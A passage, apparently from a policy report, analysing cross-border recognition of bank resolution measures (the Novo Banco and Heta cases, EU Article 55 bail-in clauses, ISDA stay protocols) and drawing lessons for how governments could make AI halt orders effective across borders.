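The government thus removed a legal duty when it conflicted with foreign policy, without having to argue that any of the five grounds applied. Something similar could easily happen with AI. The foreign projects a government most wants to halt may well belong to companies in a rival state, and a recognition duty between rivals would probably be among the first that governments remove.

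### The EU, Hong Kong and the United States

Britain modelled its statute on Article 94 of the EU directive, which involves more authorities. If Tarn had significant branches in two member states, a college of the authorities concerned would try to reach a joint decision. Without a college or an agreement, each national authority would decide for itself, so Tarn's bail-in could take effect in one member state but not in another. The grounds for refusal in Article 95 are nearly the same as Britain's, except that the last covers any effect contrary to national law. Recognition between EU members follows separate rules.

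Britain's statute imposes a duty to decide whether to recognise a foreign resolution action. Hong Kong's Financial Institutions (Resolution) Ordinance instead allows the resolution authority to recognise one after consulting the Financial Secretary, and Singapore's law also leaves recognition to the authority's discretion. A foreign authority can ask for recognition in either place, but it has a weaker claim to an answer than in Britain.

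The United States has no recognition statute specifically for bank resolution. A foreign authority's main option is Chapter 15 of the Bankruptcy Code, which lets a bankruptcy court recognise a foreign insolvency proceeding, including one run by an administrative body. A Delaware court used it to recognise Ireland's liquidation of the former Anglo Irish Bank. Tarn has no American branch, so A's authority could try Chapter 15 for the bail-in of Tarn's New York bonds, although a liquidation is a weak precedent for a bail-in. The court can grant urgent relief before it decides on recognition, an interim protection that the British statute lacks.

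Chapter 15 would not help with a stay on swaps, because the Code protects counterparties' rights to terminate them. Chapter 15 also excludes any foreign bank that has a branch or agency in the United States, as many of the largest do. If Tarn opened a branch in New York under a state licence, the state's regulator could seize the branch's property and use it to pay the branch's own creditors first. A's authority would then have to ask American courts to respect its bail-in as a matter of comity, the practice of deferring to another country's official acts, and a judge could refuse.

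## Goldman Sachs v Novo Banco and automatic recognition within the EU

Within the EU, a home authority's resolution measures take effect in every other member state as soon as they take effect at home, without an application for recognition or a decision by the host authority. The English courts had to apply this rule while Britain was still a member, in a case over a loan of about $835 million to the Portuguese bank Banco Espírito Santo (BES). The first judge read the rule narrowly, and the dispute over his reading ended only in 2018, after two appeals.

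### The two directives

The rule comes from two EU directives, which are laws that each member state must write into its legislation. The older one, *Directive 2001/24/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), covers the reorganisation and winding up of banks. Under Article 3, only the home state's authorities may decide on measures to reorganise a bank, including its branches in other member states. Home law governs these measures, and they are fully effective across the EU "without any further formalities", even against people in a country whose law contains no such measure.

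If A and B were both EU members, B could not open a separate proceeding over Tarn's branch. Ramos and Solana (2020) point out in *Bank Resolution and Creditor Distribution* that the bank rules are stricter here than the EU's general insolvency rules, which allow a second proceeding where a company has an establishment. The 2001 directive has exceptions, including for security over property in another member state, some rights to net debts against each other, and pending lawsuits. The law of the country where a lawsuit is pending determines how a measure affects the case.

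The bank recovery and resolution directive of 2014 gave authorities across the EU tools including bail-in and bridge banks. It also amended the 2001 directive so that using these tools counts as a reorganisation measure. Under Article 66 of the 2014 directive, if A's authority transfers property located in B, B must ensure that the transfer takes effect and give any help that A needs. A bail-in by A also takes effect in B if B's law governs the debt or the creditor is in B. Creditors cannot challenge the measure under B's law, because A's law determines what challenges are possible.

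Article 66 cannot bind courts outside the EU. If a fund in B holds some of Tarn's New York bonds, B's courts would have to accept the bail-in, but the fund could still sue in New York. Ramos and Solana, following Lehmann, also doubt that B has good grounds for interfering with a debt governed by non-EU law merely because the creditor is in B.

### The Oak Finance loan

According to the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Goldman Sachs International v Novo Banco SA* (2018), Oak Finance, a Luxembourg company, agreed on 30 June 2014 to lend Banco Espírito Santo (BES) $835 million in a deal that Goldman Sachs had arranged. English law governed the loan, and the English courts had exclusive jurisdiction over disputes. BES drew the whole sum on 3 July. On 30 July it reported losses of more than $3.5 billion for the first half of the year, and the next day it asked Portugal's central bank for emergency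 funding.

On 3 August the Bank of Portugal, the country's resolution authority, set up a bridge bank called Novo Banco. It transferred everything in BES's accounts to Novo Banco, apart from a list of exceptions. One exception came from Portuguese banking law, which did not allow a bridge bank to take over a debt to anyone holding more than 2% of the failed bank's shares. The balance sheet attached to the decision included the Oak loan in total liabilities without naming it.

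On 22 December, a week before the first repayment of about $53 million was due, the Bank of Portugal's board received an internal memorandum about suspicions that Oak had lent the money on behalf of Goldman Sachs and that Goldman Sachs held more than 2% of BES. Later that day, the board decided that the loan "was not transferred to Novo Banco", with effect from 3 August. Goldman Sachs replied that it had arranged the loan but was not the real lender, and that it did not hold more than 2% of the shares. In February 2015 the board kept to its decision, but recorded that a court would ultimately have to settle whether the loan was eligible for transfer.

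A claim against Novo Banco was probably worth far more than one against BES, because Novo Banco had the business worth saving and BES had what was left. Oak assigned its rights to Goldman Sachs and other investors, including New Zealand's public pension fund, and on 26 February 2015 they sued Novo Banco in London.

Novo Banco had never signed the loan agreement, so the clause giving the English courts jurisdiction bound it only if the August decision had made it the borrower. The courts therefore had to work out who owed the money before they could decide whether they had jurisdiction.

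### From the High Court to the Supreme Court

Both sides accepted that the August transfer was effective in England. According to Clifford Chance's *Limits on mutual recognition under the EU Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive* (2015), this followed from British regulations of 2004, which gave effect to reorganisation measures from other member states. The lenders built their case on that point, using Portugal's first decision to try to defeat its second.

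In August 2015 Mr Justice Hamblen accepted their argument in the High Court. He read Article 66 as covering decisions that transfer something. The December decision only declared that an earlier transfer had not happened, so he saw no duty to give it effect. On this view, Novo Banco owed the loan in England, while BES owed it in Portugal.

The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in November 2016. Enyo Law's *Judgment of the Court of Appeal* (2023), by the Bank of Portugal's solicitors, reports that all three judges thought Novo Banco had the better of the argument that it was not a party to the loan when the lenders sued. They relied on Article 3 of the 2001 directive instead of Article 66. According to the judgment, quoted in Mondaq's *Brexit briefing English law funding for European banks in focus*, English courts had to give the August decision "the same effect as it had under Portuguese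 law" when the issue arose. By then the December decision had settled that, in Portuguese law, the August decision had not transferred the loan.

The UK Supreme Court unanimously agreed on 4 July 2018. Lord Sumption, who gave the lead judgment, reasoned that the directive aims to deal with all of a bank's assets and liabilities in a single process in the home state, which is impossible if a debt belongs to one bank at home and to another abroad. He also relied on the wording of Article 3, which requires a host state to apply a measure in accordance with home law. An English court therefore could not adopt the August decision and ignore the rest of the Portuguese law that determined its effect.

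The court therefore did not need to decide whether the December decision was a transfer, a correction or something else. It was enough that everyone accepted the decision was conclusive in Portuguese law unless a Portuguese court set it aside. The lenders also argued that the decision was only provisional because they were challenging it in Portugal. Lord Sumption rejected this too, since the decision was binding in Portugal in the meantime and the 2014 directive does not let an appeal automatically suspend a resolution decision. He thought the EU law was clear enough that the court did not need to consult the EU's Court of Justice.

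The lenders had to challenge the decision in the Portuguese administrative courts. If they won there, the dispute over the loan might return to the English courts. Morrison & Foerster's *English Law Routes Exhausted for Banco Esporito Santo Creditors* advises creditors to bring such challenges quickly, because the time limits are short. Creditors must challenge decisions by EU bodies such as the Single Resolution Board in the EU's own courts, typically within two months.

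This is a very strong form of recognition, because the English courts did not have to decide whether Goldman Sachs really held more than 2% of BES, which was central to the lenders' complaint. The Bank of Portugal could have been wrong on that point and still won in London. The lenders' remedy in Portugal was slow, however, and their case was still undecided three and a half years after the December decision.

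Automatic recognition did not bring quick certainty either. The English litigation took about 40 months, nearly as long as the 47 the Bank of England took to decide on PrivatBank. But the Portuguese decision remained in force at home throughout, and the High Court had ruled only that the claim could proceed, not that Novo Banco had to pay.

### An exception for lawsuits already under way

A Spanish customer later had more success than Goldman Sachs. In 2008, when she was 68 and had no financial knowledge, she paid BES's Spanish branch about €166,000 for preference shares in Kaupthing, an Icelandic bank. In February 2015 she sued Novo Banco's Spanish branch, and that October a court annulled the sale and ordered a full refund. On 29 December the Bank of Portugal decided that liabilities of this kind had stayed with BES, and that any that had passed to Novo Banco would return to BES with effect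 from August 2014. An annex to the decision listed her lawsuit.

In *Banco de Portugal and Others* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Spanish courts did not have to accept this change unconditionally. The exception for pending lawsuits covered the substance of her claim as well as the procedure. Automatic recognition would also have violated legal certainty and her right to an effective remedy. Portugal argued that she could have challenged the decision in Portuguese courts within three months, but the court found this irrelevant to the case she had already brought in Spain.

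The Bank of Portugal maintained that it had only clarified its August decision, but the judges proceeded on the Spanish court's view that it had changed that decision. On that basis, timing explains the difference from the Oak case. The Bank of Portugal decided on the Oak loan two months before the lenders sued, but decided on the Spanish claim after the customer had won.

Similar problems could easily arise with AI halt orders. A government would probably amend its order as it learned which servers and copies of a system the developer was using. Under a rule like Article 3, foreign courts would have to follow the amendments, but a customer who had already sued the compute provider might not be bound by them. A recognition statute for halt orders should therefore cover amendments and specify what happens to pending cases.

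### Why a Munich court refused to recognise Austria's measures

*England and Germany Limit Bank Resolution Obligations* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, September 2015) compared the High Court's ruling, which still stood at the time, with a Munich judgment from three months earlier. The defendant in Munich was Heta, a state-owned company winding down the failed Austrian bank Hypo Alpe Adria.

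In July 2014 Austria published a law cancelling some of Hypo's debts. A separate law turned the bank into a wind-down company, Heta, and on 30 October the Austrian regulator, the FMA, ended its banking licence. *Zur (Vor-)Wirkung und zu den Umsetzungsverpflichtungen von EU-Richtlinien* (Pirker and Epiney, 2017) explains that the statute putting the 2014 directive into Austrian law took effect in January 2015 and expressly covered Heta, although it was no longer a bank. On 1 March 2015 the FMA used that statute to issue a *Mandatsbescheid* (2015) postponing payment of Heta's debts until 31 May 2016.

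BayernLB, a bank controlled by the state of Bavaria, had once owned Hypo and wanted €2.4 billion back. On 8 May 2015 the Munich court ordered Heta to pay €1.03 billion and 1.29 billion Swiss francs plus interest, as Poltz reported for Reuters.

According to Ramos and Solana, the court found that the Austrian measures fell outside both directives because they liquidated a company instead of reorganising it, and the company was not a bank. The court also thought that the administrative decision merely carried out an act of parliament, which the recognition rules did not cover. The remaining option was a provision of EU contract law that allows a court to give effect to another country's overriding public-interest rules. The court declined to use it because it thought Austria was protecting its own public finances at the expense of German creditors, not protecting financial stability.

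Ramos and Solana call these arguments "puzzling". In an earlier case about the Icelandic bank LBI, the EU's Court of Justice had required France to recognise measures based on legislation. Protecting public funds is also one of the 2014 directive's aims. Recognition is hardly automatic if courts can examine a foreign government's motives before recognising a measure.

The Munich court's strongest reason is that Hypo had no licence, but this applies better to the payment freeze than to the cancellation of debts, because Austria published the cancellation law three months before Hypo lost its licence. The scope of the 2014 directive was not obvious either. In another creditor's case against Heta, a Vienna court referred questions about the directive's definitions to the Court of Justice of the European Union (notice in *RMF Financial Holdings/Heta Asset Resolution AG*, 2016).

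Lehmann is harsher on Austria, calling Heta a striking example of "abusive and discriminating resolution". Austria's own Constitutional Court held on 3 July 2015 that the cancellation law violated the right to property, partly because it cancelled subordinated claims due before 30 June 2019 but spared later ones (Wutscher, *Hypo Reorganization Act Violates Right to Property*, 2017). The court did not address the payment freeze, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Heta Asset Resolution Alert* (2015).

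On the day of the Munich judgment, Heta announced in *Equity Substitution Act (EKEG) proceedings* (2015) that it would appeal. Ramos and Solana report that it did not appeal, because the Constitutional Court had annulled the law, and that the judgment became final. Legal Monitor (2015) reported that by 7 July the Austrian and Bavarian governments had approved an agreement in principle to end their lawsuits. The Munich ruling is therefore weak authority, but it shows how a court can avoid automatic recognition by finding that a measure falls outside the definitions.

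An AI developer could create the same difficulty deliberately. If a statute recognised only halt orders against "AI developers", a company facing such an order might move its model to an affiliate that had never developed AI. The statute would need to cover orders against whoever controls or runs the model.

### Lehmann's case for a model law

Lehmann drew on both cases in 2016, before the Court of Appeal had ruled on the Oak loan. Oxford Law Blogs' *How to Make Cross-border Bank Resolution More Effective* (2016) summarizes the argument. Authorities can agree to cooperate, but a creditor can take the dispute to court, so whether a resolution is effective ultimately depends on judges. Non-binding principles like the FSB's are therefore not enough. Lehmann wanted a more stable and uniform text, perhaps a guide for legislators but ideally a model law, which is a ready-made statute that countries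 can adopt.

The later rulings support the point about courts. Lord Sumption's reasoning depended on the binding words of Article 3, and the Bank of Portugal could not have won on principles that only encouraged cooperation. But the cases also show the limits of a uniform text, because the EU had one and both the High Court and the Munich court found reasons not to apply it. Two appeals corrected the High Court's decision, but the Munich judgment stood.

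A model law would probably do less than the EU directives, because each country could change the wording when adopting it and countries outside the EU have no common court to settle what it means. It would still be a great improvement for Tarn's bondholders and A's authority, who cannot now predict what a New York judge would do. A model law could also deal explicitly with problems that arose in these cases, such as later corrections by the home authority and companies that have lost their banking licence.

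### What Brexit changed

Automatic recognition between Britain and the EU ended with the Brexit transition period at the end of 2020. In Britain, an EU member state's resolution measure is now a third-country action, and the Bank of England has to decide whether to recognise it.

That would matter in a case like BES, where the Bank of Portugal adjusted its original transfer several times. The Bank of England might have to decide whether to recognise each change. If it recognised a transfer but not a later correction, a creditor could again argue that an English-law debt had moved to the bridge bank and stayed there. If it recognised neither, the Gibbs rule would presumably leave the failed bank as the borrower in England.

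*The impact of Brexit on “bail-inable” liabilities under English law* (Lupinu, 2021) explains that EU authorities can no longer rely on EU law to make a bail-in write-down of English-law debt effective in Britain. EU banks must instead put recognition clauses in these contracts, as they have had to do in contracts under other non-EU law since January 2016. The clauses are not required if the authority is satisfied that the foreign law or a binding agreement already makes the write-down effective.

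Older contracts are harder to fix. An EU bank that borrowed under English law before 2016 had no reason to include a recognition clause, since Britain was an EU member and recognition was automatic. Adding one now generally requires the creditor's consent. Without the clause, a bail-in of that debt may fail in an English court, so the authority can count on less debt to absorb losses. A binding agreement between Britain and the EU could cover both old and new contracts.

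## The EU's bail-in recognition clauses under Article 55

Article 55 of the 2014 bank recovery and resolution directive has required EU banks to use recognition clauses since January 2016. At first the duty covered almost any contract under non-EU law that could leave a bank owing something, even hotel bookings. The EU narrowed the duty in 2019 and again in 2026, but kept it strict for bonds issued by banks it expects to resolve.

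### The rule as it stood in 2016

Suppose country A is an EU member and Tarn sells new bonds under New York law. The original Article 55, reprinted in the Council of the EU's *Article 55 BRRD 'Contractual recognition of bail-in'* (2017), required Tarn to include a term in which the holder recognises that A's authority may write down or convert the debt, and agrees to be bound if it does. Tarn needed the same term for any other liability, meaning anything it owed or might come to owe, that met four conditions:

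- The law of a third country, one outside the EU, governed the liability.
- The liability arose after the member state had begun to apply the rule.
- EU law did not exclude it from bail-in, as it does insured deposits, secured debts and some debts to employees and critical suppliers.
- It was not a deposit from an individual or a small or medium-sized firm.

Member states had until 1 January 2016 to apply Article 55, and Germany started a year early, according to Clifford Chance's September 2015 briefing, *Article 55 of the BRRD*. Under the draft technical standards, Tarn would also have to add the clause to an older contract if it materially amended the contract or a new liability arose under it.

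The clause was not required where a foreign country's laws or agreements already made an EU bail-in effective, but Clifford Chance thought it unlikely that any country then qualified. The authority could demand a legal opinion that the clause would work under the foreign law. If the contract omitted the clause, A's authority could still bail in the debt within the EU, but the creditor had a better chance of resisting the bail-in in New York.

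### What a creditor signs

The technical standards set the minimum content of the clause. According to Better Regulation's *Contents of the contractual term required by Article 55(1) of Directive 2014/59/EU* (2016), the counterparty must acknowledge and accept that the authority may use its write-down and conversion powers, and the clause must describe those powers.

Two trade bodies, AFME for wholesale banking and ICMA for the bond market, worked with law firms on a standard text in 2015. The version in ICMA's *Article 55 of the BRRD and post-Brexit transition period* (2020) is for liabilities other than bonds, such as a bank's duties when it underwrites a company's bond issue. In paraphrase, it has these elements:

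| Element | What the creditor accepts | What it does for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | The clause overrides every other term and any other agreement between the two sides | The creditor cannot fall back on the promise to pay in full |
| Acknowledgement | The authority may use its bail-in powers on what the bank owes under this contract | The creditor cannot claim surprise |
| Reduction or cancellation | The creditor may receive less, or nothing | The write-down has a basis in the contract |
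| Conversion | The creditor may receive shares or other securities, from the bank or another company | The authority can recapitalise the bank, or use a bridge bank |
| New payment terms | Interest, maturity and payment dates may change, and payments may stop for a time | The authority can reschedule a debt without cancelling it |
| Variation | The contract changes as far as the authority considers necessary | Leftover terms cannot obstruct the bail-in |
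| Definitions | The powers are those in the relevant national law "from time to time", and the authority is whichever one has them over this bank | The clause survives changes in the law |

The clause defines the bail-in powers by reference to a schedule of national bail-in laws instead of copying them into the contract. Another trade body, the Loan Market Association, keeps the schedule up to date, so Tarn doesn't have to renegotiate its contracts each time A amends its statute. But a creditor therefore accepts powers that may not exist yet, and one who loses money to a later power might well argue in court that it never agreed to it.

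ICMA's notes to lawyers also describe how a creditor could avoid a bail-in. Under English law a party can assign the benefit of a contract but not the burden, so Tarn's creditor might sell its claim to a fund that has never consented to a bail-in. The notes advise making any assignment conditional on the bank's consent, which the bank should give only if the buyer accepts the clause.

Britain kept a version of the rule for its own banks after Brexit, so a contract under New York law in which an EU bank and a British bank owe each other obligations now needs clauses recognising both regimes.

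### Hotel rooms, letters of credit and clearing systems

The FSB's draft guidance had asked for clauses in debt instruments, but Article 55 covered a much wider range of liabilities. *Contractual recognition of bail-in* (2015), by the industry group AFME, describes what this meant in practice. Six banks alone had identified 230 branches of EU institutions in 47 jurisdictions outside the EU. Each branch rents offices, hires cars, books flights and buys electricity, mostly under local law and on the supplier's standard terms.

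Trade finance was a more serious problem. In a letter of credit, a bank promises on behalf of its customer, the importer, to pay an exporter who presents the right documents. The exporter often has no contract with the bank that could include a recognition clause, and may be on another continent.

Another objection was that the original rule required the clause even for indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's loss. A bank that joins a group of lenders, for example, typically promises to indemnify the bank that administers the loan. It will probably never have to pay anything, and an authority trying to restore a failing bank's capital over a weekend can do little with a debt that may never exist.

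Clearing and settlement systems, which process trades between financial firms, have one rulebook for all their members. AFME thought it very unlikely that a system outside the EU would rewrite its rules for European banks. It also pointed out that EU law exempted certain debts to the EU's own systems from bail-in, but not similar debts to foreign ones. It argued that this conflicted with the Key Attributes' rule against treating creditors differently by nationality. The resolution authority would most likely leave debts to a foreign clearing system out of a bail-in anyway, since a bank that loses access to the system may be unable to keep operating.

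Some counterparties refused to accept the clause. A fund manager might have a duty to its investors not to accept such a term, and a company in a country where bail-in was unknown had little reason to sign when a local or American bank would do the same business without it. For such cases, Clifford Chance advised moving the contract to the law of an EU country, removing the liability from the contract, or using a company outside the rule's scope. None of these options helps a bank that wants to join a clearing system.

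In March 2016 a national authority asked the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts the technical standards, whether Article 55 still applied if the counterparty refused the clause. In February 2022 the EBA rejected the question without answering it, along with its other outstanding questions from before 2020.

AFME, a lobby group, gave no figures for its claim that the rule would damage European banks abroad. But its practical complaints were specific, and it proposed narrowing the rule rather than abolishing it. The rule would cover only debt instruments, debt that counts towards a bank's loss-absorbing requirement, and whatever else an authority found necessary for a particular bank.

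### The exception for impracticability

The European Commission responded by proposing a waiver. Under its first draft, a bank had to meet three conditions at once: that foreign law or an agreement already made the bail-in effective, that including the clause was impracticable, and that a waiver would not make the bank harder to resolve. Several member states objected that the first two could not both be true, according to a Council of the EU paper from February 2017.

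The governments also disagreed about who should decide what was impracticable and how far to allow waivers. One wanted the banks to decide, subject to challenge, because a waiver system would overwhelm the authorities with applications. Another wanted no waivers for G-SIBs. It argued that G-SIBs set market standards, so they had the power to impose the clause even if small banks might not, and that letting them opt out would never leave enough pressure to make the clause an international norm. Others proposed replacing "impracticable" with "impossible", or capping waivers at a small percentage of the balance sheet.

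The 2019 amendments to *Directive 2014/59/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) let a bank decide for itself that including a bail-in recognition clause is impracticable. The bank must notify its resolution authority, naming the class of liability and giving its reasons. The duty to include the clause lapses as soon as the authority receives the notice. If the authority disagrees, it must order the bank to include the clause within a reasonable time. Banks can never use the exception for unsecured bonds or the subordinated instruments that count as bank capital.

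The amendments also required the authority to examine the consequences when debts without the clause, together with debts that it could not or probably would not bail in for other reasons, exceeded 10% of a class. This test comes from the rule that no creditor should do worse in a resolution than in a liquidation. Suppose $10 billion of a bank's debts rank equally, and a liquidation would cost each creditor 20%, or $2 billion in total. The bail-in has to cover the same $2 billion. If the holders of $2 billion of debts without the clause collect in full abroad, the creditors holding the other $8 billion must bear the whole loss, which is 25% of what they are owed. They are then due compensation of 5%, or $400 million, from a fund that the banking industry pays for.

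A gap of 10% is tolerable in a bail-in because other creditors can cover it, but it could make an AI halt order ineffective. A developer that loses nine of its ten compute providers may be unable to finish training a model but could still run a finished one on the tenth.

### What counted as impracticable

The 2019 amendments left the EBA to define when a bank could omit the clause as "impracticable". Its draft did not accept a counterparty's refusal as a ground, which was surely right. Otherwise, any creditor could have exempted itself by refusing, and a bank that wanted to keep a client happy would have been unlikely to argue.

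The draft also rejected an exception for liabilities that arise only if the bank breaches the contract, but the industry had the better case here. *Response to eBA consults on technical standards on impracticability of contractual recognition*, a submission on behalf of the syndicated loan market, pointed out that a recital to the 2019 amendments gave this situation as an example of impracticability. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority had also accepted it as one, so British banks could leave the clause out of loan documents where EU banks would have to negotiate for it.

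They also made a legal argument that the clause is useless when a bank breaks a promise in a loan agreement, such as a promise to keep the borrower's information confidential. Nobody knows what the bank owes until a court decides. From then on the debt arises from the judgment, and a judgment from a court in New York contains no bail-in clause. This argument is convincing if the judgment comes before the bail-in, but if the bail-in comes first, the bank can still rely on the clause while the case is being heard.

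The Single Resolution Board, or SRB, took a practical line. It listed four preliminary categories for which banks could use a simplified notification:

1. trade finance under internationally agreed frameworks;
2. project finance on official standard terms;
3. services from clearing, settlement and similar systems whose terms are not open to negotiation;
4. minor operating costs where the supplier sets the terms.

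Apart from project finance, these are largely the problems AFME described in 2015. Banks no longer had to negotiate recognition clauses for liabilities such as hotel bills, but they still had to notify the resolution authority when they left the clauses out.

### The 2026 directive

The EU published a further set of amendments on 20 April 2026. The recitals in the Council of the EU's text state that the requirements and the notification procedure were "unnecessarily broad, complex and burdensome" for their purpose. Member states must apply the new rules from 12 May 2028, and until then the 2019 procedure continues.

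Under the new rules, a bank that finds the clause impracticable can leave it out without prior notice. It has to notify the authority only when debts without the clause exceed 10% of a class that includes debt eligible to absorb losses. The authority may then order the bank to include the clause, but is no longer required to. It can also tell the bank to change how it uses the exception. The grounds for impracticability stay the same.

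Companies that nobody plans to bail in are also exempt from the duty. These are banks whose resolution plan provides for ordinary insolvency, and subsidiaries that the authority would not resolve separately from their group. The authority can still impose the clause on any of them individually. The exemption is sensible because a clause recognising a bail-in is of little use to a bank that would go into liquidation.

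Wholly contingent liabilities no longer need the clause either, because the directive excludes them from bail-in. If Tarn has promised to cover a client's losses from possible future lawsuits, the contract doesn't need a clause for that promise, but the clause is still necessary if Tarn has already done something that will cost it money and only the amount or date is uncertain. Clifford Chance expects this change to have only a limited impact, because many other liabilities remain covered. A bank's lawyers may also find it easier to keep the clause in every contract than to separate the two kinds of liability.

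Resolution authorities will get an overview of a bank's liabilities under non-EU law instead of individual notices. For resolution planning, they can require a description of these liabilities that gives their amounts, maturities, governing law and ranking, and says whether the contracts contain the recognition clause. This is probably more useful than separate notices about letters of credit, because the authorities can see how much of a bank's debt might escape a bail-in, and under which country's law.

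The EU's position is now close to what AFME asked for in 2015, with the clause required mainly in the debts that would bear losses. The change took eleven years to legislate and will apply two years after that.

### Why banks still put the clause in their bonds

The EU uses the incentive that the FSB proposed in 2014. If a liability lacks the required recognition clause, it cannot count towards the minimum loss-absorbing capital and debt that a bank must maintain, whether the bank forgot the clause or found it impracticable to include. Both rounds of amendment kept this rule.

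Suppose Tarn needs $18 billion of equity and eligible bonds to meet its requirement. It has $6 billion of equity and $14 billion of otherwise eligible bonds, which is $2 billion more than it needs if all the bonds include a bail-in recognition clause. If $5 billion of the bonds lack the clause, only $15 billion counts and Tarn must raise another $3 billion. Under the 2026 package, member states must also be able to impose fines of up to 10% of turnover on banks that miss their requirement, according to Clifford Chance's *New EU rules on bank crisis management and deposit insurance (Part 1)* (2026).

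This works better than a general duty because the penalty affects the liabilities for which the clause matters. Tarn would never count an electricity bill as loss-absorbing debt, so it loses nothing when the supplier refuses the clause. If a bond lacks the clause, Tarn stands to lose the main benefit of issuing it. Tarn also writes the terms of its own bonds, whereas the other side writes them when Tarn joins a clearing system or rents an office. An investor who dislikes the clause can buy something else or ask for a higher yield.

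The same difference would matter for AI. A large cloud company usually sets its own standard terms, so a government with authority over the company could order it to include a halt clause, and customers would mostly have to accept it. A rule that required each developer to obtain the clause from a foreign cloud company would put developers in the same position as banks dealing with clearing systems. Governments would also have to find an incentive, since compute providers have no equivalent of the loss-absorbing requirement. For example, a public body could refuse to buy from providers whose contracts lacked the clause.

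### Would a foreign court enforce it?

Clifford Chance warned in 2015 that a recognition clause makes a successful challenge to a bail-in less likely but does not rule one out. The clause may also conflict with local rules that protect consumers, employees or investors, and converting bonds into shares raises questions under US securities law.

The PrivatBank and Oak loan cases do not test a bail-in recognition clause, because both were decided on recognition by statute. Clifford Chance's note on the 2026 amendments cites no ruling on such a clause, though a note about compliance might not mention one. A proper test would need an EU bank in resolution, a debt under foreign law that contains the clause, and a creditor with enough at stake to sue abroad. That combination is probably rare. Until such a test, authorities have to rely on legal opinions, in which lawyers hired by the banks predict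 how a court would rule.

A London court would probably enforce the clause in an ordinary bond, because the Gibbs rule is no obstacle once the creditor has agreed to the bail-in under English law. A judge would need some special reason not to hold the creditor to that agreement. New York courts also generally enforce commercial contracts, so the clause should put A's authority in a much better position there than an appeal to comity would.

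Debts of uncertain amount are harder to write down. The 2026 directive lets an authority write such a debt down to zero during the resolution, and the write-down takes effect once the amount is final. This answers the loan market's point about judgments in EU courts. A New York court would have to base the same result on the wording of the clause, and the 2015 model text covers liabilities "arising under" the contract without mentioning judgments.

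## The ISDA resolution stay protocols and the rules that made banks' clients sign

A bondholder who rejects a bail-in has to sue, but a swap counterparty with an early termination right can end the swap just by sending a notice. The derivatives trade body ISDA has published four protocols since 2014 that make such notices ineffective during a stay. Banks signed the first one at their regulators' request, but most of their clients signed only after regulators had forbidden the banks to trade with them otherwise.

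### What happened to Lehman's derivatives

Lehman Brothers was party to more than 900,000 derivatives trades when its parent company filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, according to Fleming and Sarkar's *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers*. The trades had a notional value (the amount used to calculate payments) of about $35 trillion, or 5% of the world total. By 13 November, 733,000 of them had ended.

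Most of these derivatives contracts were with Lehman's subsidiaries. But the parent had guaranteed nearly all of them, so its bankruptcy counted as a default even where the subsidiary had not filed. One subsidiary, Lehman Brothers Special Financing, did not file until 3 October. About 80% of its counterparties terminated within five weeks of the parent's bankruptcy, the largest termination of derivatives up to then.

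According to Hedge Fund Law Report, Lehman had valued its derivatives at a net $22.2 billion in its own favour at the end of August. Much of that was hard to collect. Counterparties that owed Lehman money typically kept their contracts open and stopped paying, on the grounds that Lehman was in default. Those that terminated could claim the cost of replacing their trades, which was high that autumn.

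The size of the damage is disputed. The bankruptcy examiner estimated that the abrupt filing destroyed up to $75 billion of value, including 70% of derivatives receivables worth $48 billion. Fleming and Sarkar also report the opposing view that the estate lost little on its derivatives, because counterparties had overstated their claims and the court later reduced them. Two years after the filing, Lehman had reached final settlement on only 46% of its derivatives contracts.

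### Two gaps in the national stays

No stay protected Lehman's swaps, because American bankruptcy law normally stops creditors from acting on their own but exempts derivatives. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and the EU directive of 2014 later let authorities suspend early termination rights when they take over a failing firm.

Those powers still had the same gap abroad that A's stay on Tarn's swaps faces in London. ISDA (2014) warned that national stays might not cover cross-border trades. This would have mattered a great deal for a firm like Lehman, whose companies outside the United States were subject to the insolvency laws of more than 80 jurisdictions.

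The other gap was in ordinary American bankruptcy. Many swaps contain a cross-default right, which lets a counterparty terminate because a related company has failed, even if the company it trades with is still paying. Many of the largest banks plan to put only their top holding company into proceedings if they fail, so that its shareholders and creditors bear the losses and the subsidiaries keep operating. But if the holding company goes through ordinary bankruptcy, no American statute suspends cross-default rights against the subsidiaries, and their counterparties could terminate their swaps as Lehman's did.

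According to ISDA, regulators from Germany, Japan, Switzerland, Britain and the United States asked it in November 2013 to change its standard contract so that a stay would bind a bank's counterparties no matter which country's law governed their swaps.

### One letter for thousands of contracts

Most privately negotiated swaps fall under an ISDA Master Agreement, a standard contract that two parties sign once and use for all their later trades. To change it, they normally have to negotiate an amendment, so if twenty banks each had agreements with the same thousand clients, changing them all would take 20,000 amendments.

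A protocol replaces these with one letter from each party, or 1,020 in this example. The party generates an adherence letter on ISDA's website, signs it, uploads it and pays a fee, which was $500 for the 2014 protocol. It cannot change the letter's wording. Once ISDA accepts the letter, the protocol amends every existing master agreement between that party and anyone else who has signed. If another firm signs a year later, its contracts with the first party change too, without either contacting the other.

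A party that has signed a protocol can give notice in October that it will not be bound towards firms that sign after the end of the year. The amendments it has already made stay in force. Two parties can still agree to undo the amendments to their own contract, though a bank subject to the later rules might break those rules by doing so.

The protocol amends a contract only if every party to it has signed, and a company that guarantees a swap must sign separately for its guarantee to be covered. A new master agreement needs a sentence that incorporates the protocol. An investment manager can sign for all its funds in one letter, but only if each fund has authorized it to.

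One amendment worked for thousands of contracts because the ISDA Master Agreement was already standard when regulators asked for the change. A protocol for AI halt orders would have to fit each cloud company's own terms unless providers and customers adopted a common text.

### What the 2014 protocol says

Section 1 extends a bank's home resolution regime to contracts governed by foreign law. Each party accepts the regime that applies to its counterparty and to certain related companies, such as a parent or guarantor. If the bank fails, the other party can terminate the contract only to the extent that the law of the bank's home country would allow if it governed the contract.

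In its guide to the protocol, ISDA (2014) gives the example of a British bank holding company whose American subsidiary has swaps with an American counterparty under New York law. If the holding company enters resolution in Britain, a New York court might ignore the British stay and let the counterparty terminate its swaps with the subsidiary. The protocol addresses this by having the counterparty agree in advance to be bound by the British rules.

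Section 1 automatically covers the regimes of France, Germany, Japan, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. Regimes in other FSB member countries qualify only if they meet certain conditions, including a stay of no more than two business days and protection for netting, which lets two parties offset all their gains and losses and pay only the difference. A regime must meet these conditions both when it first qualifies and when an authority uses it.

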